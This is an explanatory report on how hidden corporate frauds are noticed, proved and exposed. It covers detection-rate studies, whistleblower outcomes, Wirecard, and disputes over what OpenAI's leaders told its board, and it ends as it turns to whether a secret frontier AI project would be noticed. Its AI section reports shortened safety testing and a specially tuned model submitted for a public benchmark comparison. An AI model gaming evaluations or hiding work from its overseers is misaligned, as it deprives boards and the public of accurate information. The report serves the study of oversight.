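More frauds stay hidden for many years than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some are much easier to find than others. Suppose 50 of 100 secrets each have a 50 percent chance of coming out each year, and the other 50 each have a 10 percent chance. In the first year, 30 of the 100 come out. In the second year, 17 of the remaining 70 do, or 24 percent, and in the third, about 10 of the remaining 53, or 19 percent. The average rate falls because the secrets that are easier to find come out sooner, even though each remaining secret is as likely to come out as before.

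The rate of discovery for a single secret can also change suddenly. The risk that someone would discover Volkswagen's software was slight before the road tests and much greater afterward. At Olympus, each new accounting rule forced the people who knew the secret to arrange more deals, any of which an auditor or a journalist could ask about.

The law can also change the rate. In 1993 the United States revised its leniency program, which rewards cartel members for confessing. Harrington and Wei therefore based their estimates on cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, because later ones may have faced quite different odds.

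### What exposed cases leave out

These figures cover only secrets that somebody found. If undiscovered secrets differ from the discovered ones, the figures are misleading, a problem known as *selection bias*.

Studying only the cartels that were caught may bias estimates of their length less than one would expect, because two errors work in opposite directions. If some cartels are easier to catch than others, the known cases include too many of the easy ones, which also tend to be short, so the average is too low. If some cartels fall apart faster than others, the known cases include too few of those, because they end before anyone catches them, and this makes the average too high. Harrington and Wei studied 224 American cartels that lasted 5.8 years on average, and estimated that the true average for all cartels, caught or not, was between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. The real lengths are probably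 somewhat greater than these figures, because the official start date is often the earliest date for which investigators have evidence, or one that the two sides negotiated.

It is much harder to say how many secrets never come out, because nobody can calculate that from exposed cases alone. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate the *detection likelihood*, the share of all concealed misconduct that is ever exposed.

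Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. After Enron failed, all of these companies came under suspicion and had to find a new auditor, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds among Andersen's clients. The companies could not have prepared for this, because nobody had expected Andersen to collapse.

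Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Their reasoning starts from a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

Nobody can observe the share of companies that commit fraud. It equals the share that commit fraud and get caught, which can be counted, divided by the likelihood that a fraud is detected.

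A hypothetical example shows how Andersen's collapse helps researchers estimate the likelihood that fraud is detected in ordinary times. Suppose there are 90 frauds among 1,000 Andersen clients and another 90 among 1,000 other companies. Intense scrutiny exposes all 90 among Andersen's clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 30 among the others. The detection likelihood in ordinary times is therefore 30 out of 90, or one-third. A researcher who knows only how many frauds were exposed in each group can calculate this by assuming that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients.

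The results from real data were similar. Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct and got estimates ranging from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases. Their best estimate, 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the frauds that auditors exposed with restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. The second assumption is most plausible for these two kinds of problems because a new auditor is most likely to find them.

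In an average year around that time, about 3.4 percent of large public companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. An estimated two-thirds of frauds never came to light, so the total share committing fraud in an average year was roughly 10 percent (3.4 divided by 0.33), with an interval from 7 to 14 percent.

### How far to trust the estimate

Dyck and colleagues found support for the first assumption: Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The assumption needed checking because Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, and its other clients might have been worse than average too. Andersen had more utilities and fewer banks among its clients, but leaving out one industry or region at a time changed most of the results only a little. The results for the smallest category, which had just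 21 frauds in all, changed more.

They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The gap should have persisted if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. If the scrutiny had merely brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer than the other companies in those years.

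The second assumption is almost certainly false, since no audit finds everything. If some frauds stayed hidden even at Andersen's former clients, the true detection likelihood is below one-third and fraud is more common than the estimate implies. Extra scrutiny of other companies after Enron would bias the estimate in the same direction.

The share of real fraud that stays hidden could instead be smaller than two-thirds, because the data consist of alleged frauds. Dyck and colleagues left out lawsuits that judges dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million, but the rest also ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had meant to deceive. Restatements need not involve fraud. A nervous new auditor might have demanded corrections that another auditor would have let pass, and lawyers might have sued a former Andersen client on weaker evidence. Part of the gap between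 the groups would then reflect a greater readiness to accuse former Andersen clients.

Estimates from other methods vary widely. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs said that 18 percent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a statistical model that puts fraud among newly listed companies at 10 to 15 percent. Another model implies that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with only a 6 percent chance of being detected, but it includes milder offenses. It seems safe to say that a large share of misreporting never comes out, but the exact share is much less certain.

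The estimate is also limited to large American companies around 2001, though Dyck speculates in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that the ratio in Canada is much the same. The estimate covers false accounts and misleading statements to investors. A hidden project would enter the data only if it led to one of these, so there is no comparable figure for projects like Dragonfly.

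Still, a detection likelihood of one-third affects how to interpret the annual rates. If every secret had a constant 15 percent chance of exposure each year and could end no other way, all of them would eventually come out. If only a third ever do, the rest must end quietly or stay hidden. In the cartel example, where the authorities catch 5 percent a year and another 10 percent fall apart, a third are also eventually caught. Combining figures for cartels and accounting fraud is only an illustration, but at a 5 percent annual detection rate, a secret that its keepers never abandoned would have a 63 percent chance of lasting nine years.

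## Who notices, who proves it and who makes it public

Perhaps a third of accounting frauds at large American companies ever come out. When one does, several people have usually helped expose it, because detection involves three different acts. *Noticing* means seeing that something doesn't fit the company's account of itself. *Proving* means finding evidence that rules out the innocent explanations. *Forcing disclosure* means publishing the facts, or leaving the company no better choice than to admit them.

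At Volkswagen, for example, university researchers noticed the dirty exhaust, but only the regulators could make the company answer for it.

| Case | Who noticed, apart from those hiding it | Who proved it | Who or what forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | University researchers | Regulators' further tests and an employee's admission | Regulators, by threatening to refuse certificates |
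| Theranos | Laboratory staff | Federal inspectors | The *Wall Street Journal*, with four former employees |
| Enron's Raptors | Several employees | The board's own investigation | The falling stock price |
| GM's ignition switch | A police officer and university researchers | An engineer working for a victim's parents | Probably the parents' lawsuit |
| Boeing's MCAS | Nobody on record before the first crash | Investigators, from Boeing's records | The first crash |
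| Google's Dragonfly | Staff on the project | Colleagues who searched the code | An employee who went to the press |
| Uber's Greyball | Portland officers whose rides fell through | Current and former employees, with documents | The *New York Times* |
| FTX's exemption | LedgerX employees | Prosecutors, with three insiders and the code | Customers withdrawing their money |
| Olympus | A small magazine | An investigating panel | Michael Woodford, the president whom the board dismissed |
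| Daihatsu | A whistleblower | An independent committee | The same whistleblower |

In seven of the ten cases (all but Volkswagen, GM and Uber), the proof in the table came after the matter was public. By then investigators could demand records, and colleagues knew what to look for. So a secret can come out before anyone can prove it if somebody is willing to act on a suspicion, as FTX's customers were when they feared for their deposits.

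No outside auditor appears in the table. Olympus's auditor objected to some of the deals and lost the job. Boards appear only where they ordered an investigation after the news was out.

### 216 alleged frauds

Ten well-known cases could easily mislead. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, asked who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. (The same three economists later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden.)

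"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. It then removed the suits that looked weak, using much the same tests as a later study by the same researchers. The remaining 216 are still only allegations.

Like the later study, this one misses most hidden projects. It also misses any fraud that a board discovered early and stopped quietly, so it can't show how well boards do their job.

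Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually when a new chief executive arrived or the company ran into financial trouble. The percentages people often quote from this study are shares of the other 152 frauds.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when larger frauds count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1 percent | 16.8 percent |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5 percent | 13.9 percent |
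| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8 percent | 15.9 percent |
| Media | 20 | 13.2 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5 percent | 7.4 percent |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3 percent | 2.3 percent |

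The last column weights each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed it. With this weighting, journalists account for almost a quarter of the total, presumably because a scoop about a giant company is worth far more to a reporter than one about a small subsidiary's books.

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes looking for false accounts, together exposed about one in six frauds. Industry regulators such as the aviation and drug agencies exposed more than the SEC did, although they were often looking for something else. Banks exposed none, even though they often know a good deal about a client's finances. At Enron and Olympus, bankers had helped build the structures that hid the losses.

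### Why a newspaper gets the credit for Enron

Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case to decide who had exposed each fraud. They were looking for "the initial force that starts the landslide", which was not necessarily the person the press later called the whistleblower. A research assistant and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, and the economists classified all the cases again a year later.

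This rule credits whoever started the public exposure, however accurate their account, so for Enron the credit goes to Jonathan Weil's September 2000 article in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sherron Watkins wrote her letter eleven months later and sent it to Kenneth Lay, not to anyone outside the company. By then short sellers had been betting against Enron for most of a year and the stock had fallen a long way. Her letter accurately described the Raptors, which Weil's article didn't mention.

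The rule is defensible, but it treats noticing a problem, proving it and making it public as one act. Weil noticed that energy traders' profits rested on estimates, but he didn't prove a fraud, and Enron's disclosures of October 2001 had more to do with its stock price than with his article. An equally reasonable rule would credit whoever first understood the central deception. Vincent Kaminski would then be a candidate, because he objected to an early version of the Raptors in 1999.

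The figure for short sellers has the same problem. Going by the news alone, they exposed only five frauds. But short sellers have reasons to stay anonymous, so Dyck and colleagues looked for unusually heavy short selling in the three months before each fraud came out, and credited short sellers wherever they found it. This reassigned 17 cases to short sellers, including ten that the company itself had seemed to reveal. Heavy short selling is decent evidence that somebody had noticed something, but weaker evidence that the short sellers made it public.

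The study may undercount employees. It credits the media only when an article cites no other source, named or unnamed. Under that rule, employees would get the credit for Carreyrou's article on Theranos, because he cited them. But if an insider tips off a reporter and asks not to be mentioned at all, the media get the credit. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If five of the 20 media cases began that way, the employees' share would rise from 17 to 20 percent, and the media's would fall from 13 to 10 percent.

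The proportions are almost unchanged in the 112 cases with the strongest evidence about who came first, which is somewhat reassuring. Stock prices also fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the chosen date, so the articles the economists picked usually did contain news.

### What speaking up costs

Few frauds can go on without several employees knowing, and employees often learn of one just by doing their jobs. A short seller may have to read years of filings to learn less. Yet employees expose only about one fraud in six, and what happens to those who do explains much of this.

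In 37 percent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those whose names came out, 82 percent (14 of 17) said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. George Galatis, an engineer who raised safety problems at Northeast Utilities, said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

These numbers are small, rest largely on the employees' own accounts, and cover only people who decided to speak. Employees who expected even worse treatment probably kept quiet, so a typical employee who spoke up may be treated worse than these were.

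Ted Beatty, a management trainee at Dynegy, which almost merged with Enron, tried hard to profit from what he knew. He began betting against Dynegy's stock but stopped when he realized this was insider trading. He then approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but got only one small consulting contract. He couldn't find another job, and somebody broke into his home.

People who reveal fraud against the US government can do much better. The False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Three such suits in the sample had paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The $70 million went to Jim Alderson, who had exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved through five towns in ten years.

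The government pays for a large part of American healthcare, so a healthcare employee has a much better chance of qualifying for a reward for exposing fraud than, for example, an employee of a software company. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds and 14 percent of the frauds in other industries.

The gap is large, but the 41 percent represents only seven of 17 cases. Dyck and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. Employees in heavily regulated industries might feel more strongly about misconduct, but they were no more likely to expose a fraud. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more staff see what executives do. Employees did speak up less in industries with more layers, but this didn't account for the healthcare gap.

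The original sample shows no sign that rewards attract false accusations. Of the healthcare suits, 13 of 30 (43%) dropped out as weak, against 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. This comparison covers only shareholder lawsuits, though, and most employee complaints never lead to one.

Congress extended the idea in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, under which the SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that already faced similar rewards under state law with companies that did not, and found that accounting fraud became less likely at the second group once the federal rewards began. If that is right, a reward can deter fraud even when no one claims it, since managers tempted to cheat know what a subordinate could earn by reporting them.

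### Auditors and journalists

Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within months, compared with about 15 percent when somebody else exposed the fraud. In a normal year, 5 percent of large companies changed auditors. The auditors who exposed fraud did not make up for their losses by winning significantly more new clients.

Journalists had better reasons to publish. Dyck and coauthors followed 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud and compared them with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. Within a year, 18 percent of the 17 had moved up and none had moved down. Of the others, 10 percent had moved up and 12 percent had moved down. Almost all of the newspaper scoops appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. This may be because only a rich and respected paper can afford to offend a big advertiser, or because insiders take their secrets to the most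 widely read papers.

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 gave independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors, banned audit firms from doing most consulting for the companies they audit, and required companies to set up a channel for anonymous complaints about the accounts. It also gave whistleblowers more protection against dismissal.

Auditors' share of the exposed frauds then rose from 6 to 24 percent, or from seven cases out of 114 to nine out of 38. The rise can't all be credited to the law, because audit standards had also become stricter and every surviving firm had just watched Andersen collapse. Some of the nine cases may also have come from auditors who had replaced Andersen and were checking its old work.

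The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent. With so few cases this may be chance, but there is no sign that protection from dismissal brought more people forward. A job guarantee helps little if colleagues stop talking to you, promotions stop coming, or the company goes bankrupt because of what you revealed.

### Tips to the employer

Employees look much more important in the figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). According to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), which summarizes ACFE's newest report, 43 percent of the 2,402 frauds came to light after a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Tips also exposed 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), more than three times as many as the next most common method. In that report, employees sent 52 percent of the tips,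 customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent.

People increasingly send their tips in writing. In ACFE's 2026 data, 46 percent used a web form, 34 percent used email and 23 percent used the telephone, down from 30 percent two years earlier.

These numbers are consistent with the 17 percent. Most of the examiners' cases are thefts from an employer, so an employee who reports one is telling the victim, who can order an investigation immediately. In the lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues studied, an employee who used the same web form might be writing to the people responsible, as Tyler Shultz in effect did when he took his concerns to Holmes.

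A high number of tips per year is therefore weak evidence that a tip about a secret that benefits the company would get through. It would help more to know who reads the tips and whether that person could be the subject of one.

### Wirecard: who was believed

At Wirecard, a German payments company, people noticed early and said so in public. For years the authorities treated them as the suspects.

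Wirecard was based near Munich and joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from Asia. It said that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed card payments on its behalf, and that the proceeds were in trust accounts at banks.

The *Financial Times* began to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In February 2016 two short sellers published an anonymous report under the name Zatarra, accusing the company of money laundering. The share price fell sharply, and the German authorities investigated the short sellers for market manipulation.

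In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, heard from a colleague that a finance manager had been teaching staff to fake transactions. Gill brought in an outside law firm, whose early findings pointed to forged contracts and invented sales. Jan Marsalek, the board member whose part of the business was under suspicion, then took control of the inquiry. Wirecard pressed Gill to resign that autumn. He left with copies of the documents, and his mother contacted journalists.

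The *Financial Times* published the first of these findings on January 30, 2019. Wirecard denied them and accused the newspaper of working with short sellers. In February BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters only in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

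BaFin's suspicion was plausible, since short sellers can profit from a false accusation as well as a true one, and someone might pay for a damaging article. But a motive for lying isn't evidence that a claim is false. Gill's documents contained claims about specific customers and contracts, which somebody could check without having to trust the people who had passed the documents on.

EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts every year for about a decade, which gave everyone else a reason to doubt the critics. The *Financial Times* later reported that for several years EY hadn't checked directly with a Singapore bank that it held the money Wirecard claimed to have there, which was as much as €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly looked after the money.

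In October 2019 the newspaper published internal spreadsheets suggesting that much of the partner business was invented. Wirecard's supervisory board then hired KPMG, one of EY's main rivals, for a special audit, which management expected to clear the company. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not determine whether the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed, because Wirecard and the partners had not given it the necessary records.

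That June, EY had to decide whether to approve the 2019 accounts. The missing money was now supposed to be in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were forgeries. On June 18 Wirecard announced that it could not account for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets. It filed for insolvency a week later.

Here too, different people noticed the problem, proved it and made it public. Short sellers, reporters and Gill had noticed. The *Financial Times* forced the special audit, and KPMG's failure to find the money made it hard for EY to sign off. Two banks supplied the proof by answering a question. The decisive check took little money or effort, as it had when Mark Hood bought a $30 ignition switch from a GM dealer. The people whose job it was could have made the check years earlier, but it seemed unnecessary because they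 trusted the company's paperwork.

The collapse came five years after the newspaper's first articles and about two years after Gill's inquiry. If the regulator had gone to the banks in early 2019 instead of to the prosecutors, it could have come more than a year sooner.

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020 and on trial in Munich since December 2022 with two other former managers. He denies the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, who disappeared in 2020, and others diverted the profits and hid this from him.

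In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this speculation. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that he said extensive investigations had found no sign that the business existed or that anyone had embezzled from it. Oliver Bellenhaus, a co-defendant and the prosecution's main witness, has confirmed the central accusations. If the court convicts Braun, it may also confiscate almost €39 million.

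The judges plan to announce their verdict on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to the news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026). Prosecutors have not yet said what sentences they want, and Braun has asked for a full day to speak before the court decides, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

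## What AI companies have kept from boards, staff and the public

No developer is known to have hidden a frontier AI project from its own board. The secrets that have come out at AI companies are smaller, such as a product launch that surprised the directors and contracts that stopped former employees from criticizing the company. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders or from people who had fallen out with the company. Their credibility depends partly on whether they spoke under oath and whether they saw the events themselves.

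### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a for-profit business, but the nonprofit's board still controlled both. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

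Some outsiders guessed that OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman because a technical breakthrough had frightened them, which would have made the case similar to that of a hidden project. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired him, denied this in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). She said that Altman had spent years "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying to the board.

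Toner and others later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Few of the witnesses were neutral. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had left the board when Altman returned. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, had each founded a new AI company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, worked for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

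McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as quoted by The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The best-supported example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that she saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Zilis testified that the whole board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

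Launching ChatGPT without telling the board first is very different from running a secret training project. The directors knew that OpenAI built language models, and they could try ChatGPT once it was out. They lost the chance to ask questions before the launch. The silence counts as concealment only if somebody meant to keep the launch from them, and OpenAI's managers may have thought it was too minor to mention. To hide a training project, insiders would have to keep directors from learning that a model existed, perhaps for months. None of the former directors has accused Altman of that.

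The directors also say they did not know that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, gives the fund's size as $175 million in its collection of leaks, *Anonymous Sources*. The legal owner of a fund does not necessarily profit from it, and AIWI does not allege that Altman did. OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024. A board would still want to know about such an arrangement, for the same reason that Enron's directors should have wanted to know what Andrew Fastow earned from his partnerships.

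The evidence about safety approvals is more mixed. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer claimed at the trial that Altman had released it without a safety review. An expert on nonprofits then testified that no board could accept such conduct, but the lawyer had asked him to assume the claim was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it. Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misinformed her, but it is much less clear whether he released the model without a review.

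### A memo sent by disappearing email

Sutskever told the independent directors about the GPT-4 Turbo episode in a 52-page memo in 2023, which opens with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". He explained how he wrote it in an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the directors' discussions.

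As a director, Sutskever could have raised his concerns about Altman at any board meeting, unlike the employees at Enron and Boeing who had a warning but no route to the board. Yet he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Giving one well-informed insider a board seat may therefore not be enough to keep the board informed if that person expects the other directors to side with the chief executive.

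The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me", the same words George Shultz had used about not questioning Elizabeth Holmes. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

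Other collections have a similar weakness. In 2025 two watchdog groups published a long report called The OpenAI Files, but much of it had already appeared in the press, according to *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). A story that appears in the memo, a newspaper and a compilation may therefore come from only one witness.

Murati did not want the board to dismiss Altman, although she testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She pressed the directors to justify their decision and feared that the company would fall apart. The directors gave staff and the public little explanation. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, but within days he signed a letter asking for Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to save the company from destruction.

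According to John Carreyrou, Theranos's directors asked Elizabeth Holmes to step down, but she talked them out of it. OpenAI's directors did dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last because the employees could leave and the directors had not persuaded them to accept it.

### The outside review and Altman's reply

After Altman's return, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune (2024), and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary but not the report, as OODAloop (2024) noted.

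WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the company's finances or its statements to customers. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss him but acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. According to OpenAI's summary, his conduct "did not mandate removal".

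These findings are compatible with most of what the directors later said under oath. A board can lose trust in an executive because it believes he has withheld information, and his conduct can be serious without requiring his dismissal. The published findings leave open whether Altman kept particular facts from the directors. Zilis testified that her main concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the law firm had not told the public what really happened.

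When Altman took the stand in May 2026, he rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told his board.

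### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would build advanced AI responsibly. The company asked him to sign a promise not to criticize it. If he refused, he would lose his vested equity, the stake he had already earned. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8* (2024), Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity.

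The terms became public that spring, when the news site Vox published documents and emails about them. Everyone who received the paperwork on leaving OpenAI already knew the terms, so they were never a closely held secret. They may have stayed out of the news for so long because those who signed had promised not to criticize the company, and those who hesitated stood to lose a lot of money.

It is disputed which OpenAI leaders knew about the policies. Kokotajlo wrote that leaders who had signed off on them claimed not to have known about them. Both could be true if the leaders approved documents without reading them closely. OpenAI promised to change the policy, though thezvi read this as only a statement that it did not intend to enforce the clauses people had already signed.

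In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. They asked the companies to stop using such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked for protection for employees who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

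Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, called the last request "obviously crazy". He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets, some of them dangerous, on their own judgment, and that companies had tolerated open talk about the risks of AI because employees could be trusted with confidential material. His objection is strongest for technical details, such as how to build a model, and weaker for the existence of a project, which an employee could report to a director without revealing how anything works.

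Employees who go to a director may also be punished. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of an OpenAI safety team, wrote an internal memo warning that spies could steal the company's models. After a serious security incident, he sent it to the board. He says the company gave him an official warning for this and later fired him, and that he was told the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. This is his account, and thezvi found no reply from OpenAI in the week or so after he gave it. If it is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for giving its directors information they were entitled to.

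### What insiders told the press

AIWI selected 30 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously, and describes the 16 it connects with AI safety. Of those 16, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI (Musk's AI company), two Meta and one Anthropic. The insiders mostly went to journalists. The table lists five of the cases.

| What insiders disclosed | Who spoke | To whom | What followed, according to AIWI |
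|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had cut safety testing of major models from months to days | Eight people | *Financial Times* | Questions from Congress |
| Meta's rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | One employee | Reuters | Meta changed the rules, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies |
| Users had asked xAI's chatbot for child sexual abuse material, and xAI had reported nothing to the authorities | More than 30 workers | *Business Insider* | Criminal investigations in two countries |
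| OpenAI had become warier of publishing research on job losses | Four people | *Wired* | Press coverage |
| OpenAI had used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers | One person | *The Information* | Calls for legal protection |

The collection is a useful index but needs checking. According to its entry on GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told the board that the lawyers had approved the model. Murati testified that he told her, and the heading in Sutskever's memo also names her as the person he misled. The difference is significant because it affects whether Altman is accused of misleading the board or a colleague.

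AIWI also lists a French police raid on xAI's offices among the results of a *Washington Post* story that had appeared days earlier. Police seldom organize a raid that fast, so they had probably planned it before the story appeared. Some of the 16 cases have little to do with secrets about safety, such as one about delays in building data centers.

Two of the disclosures resemble the older case of Theranos, which ran its proficiency samples on different machines from the ones it used for patients. The people who described OpenAI's shortened tests said testers had examined earlier versions of the models than the ones the company released. According to AIWI's summary of press reports, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model for a public comparison.

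OpenAI's tool for finding leakers could make future disclosures rarer. The company's security staff reportedly gave it news articles along with internal messages and documents, and it worked out who had had access to the leaked information. This would not narrow the search much if thousands of people knew the secret, but it might if only ten did. An insider on a small hidden project would therefore have more to fear from such a tool than the person who revealed that the tool existed.

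None of the 16 cases involves a model or training project that a company's staff hid from its board. This is only weak evidence that no such projects exist, because the collection consists of things somebody chose to leak.

In the closest allegation of this kind, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for the Chinese technology company Huawei alleged in 2025 that one of its teams had passed off models made by Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other Chinese companies, as its own work. The writer had heard from colleagues that the team trained one of the models on bad data to remove traces of its origin, according to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). Nobody has publicly confirmed who the writer is.

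A research group called HonestAGI found some outside evidence of copying when it compared the internal parameters of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Their correlation was 0.927, while similar models usually stay below 0.7. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice, but that is not an admission of copying a trained model. Even if the team copied one, the comparison cannot show whether Huawei's leaders were deceived or had agreed to it. Outsiders could make the comparison only because Huawei had published the model.

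### Models the public cannot use

AI companies routinely have unreleased models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) explains that companies usually spend months testing and improving a model before they release it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, which could perform at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. Companies also have a commercial reason to wait, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it.

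Some systems stay inside a company. Google, for example, trained a coding assistant called Gemini for Google on its proprietary data, and only its staff can use it. Delaney and Acharya expected that the gap between internal and public models could widen as AI improved, and that companies might never release some important systems.

In Pozen's terms, OpenAI's mathematics model and Google's assistant were shallow secrets. The public knew they existed but could not use them. Nothing suggests that either company's directors were unaware of them. Delaney and Acharya worry instead that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot examine the dangers of a model they have no access to.

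A company can have many such models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. At a company with dozens of unreleased models, an engineer who came across one more would not find it strange. A director who knew that such models existed could still be unaware of the most important one.

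## Would a secret frontier AI project be noticed?

The optimistic argument is that a company could not keep a frontier AI project secret from its own board and staff for long. It has five premises:

1. Training or using such a system takes many people or a great deal of computing power.
2. The work leaves records.
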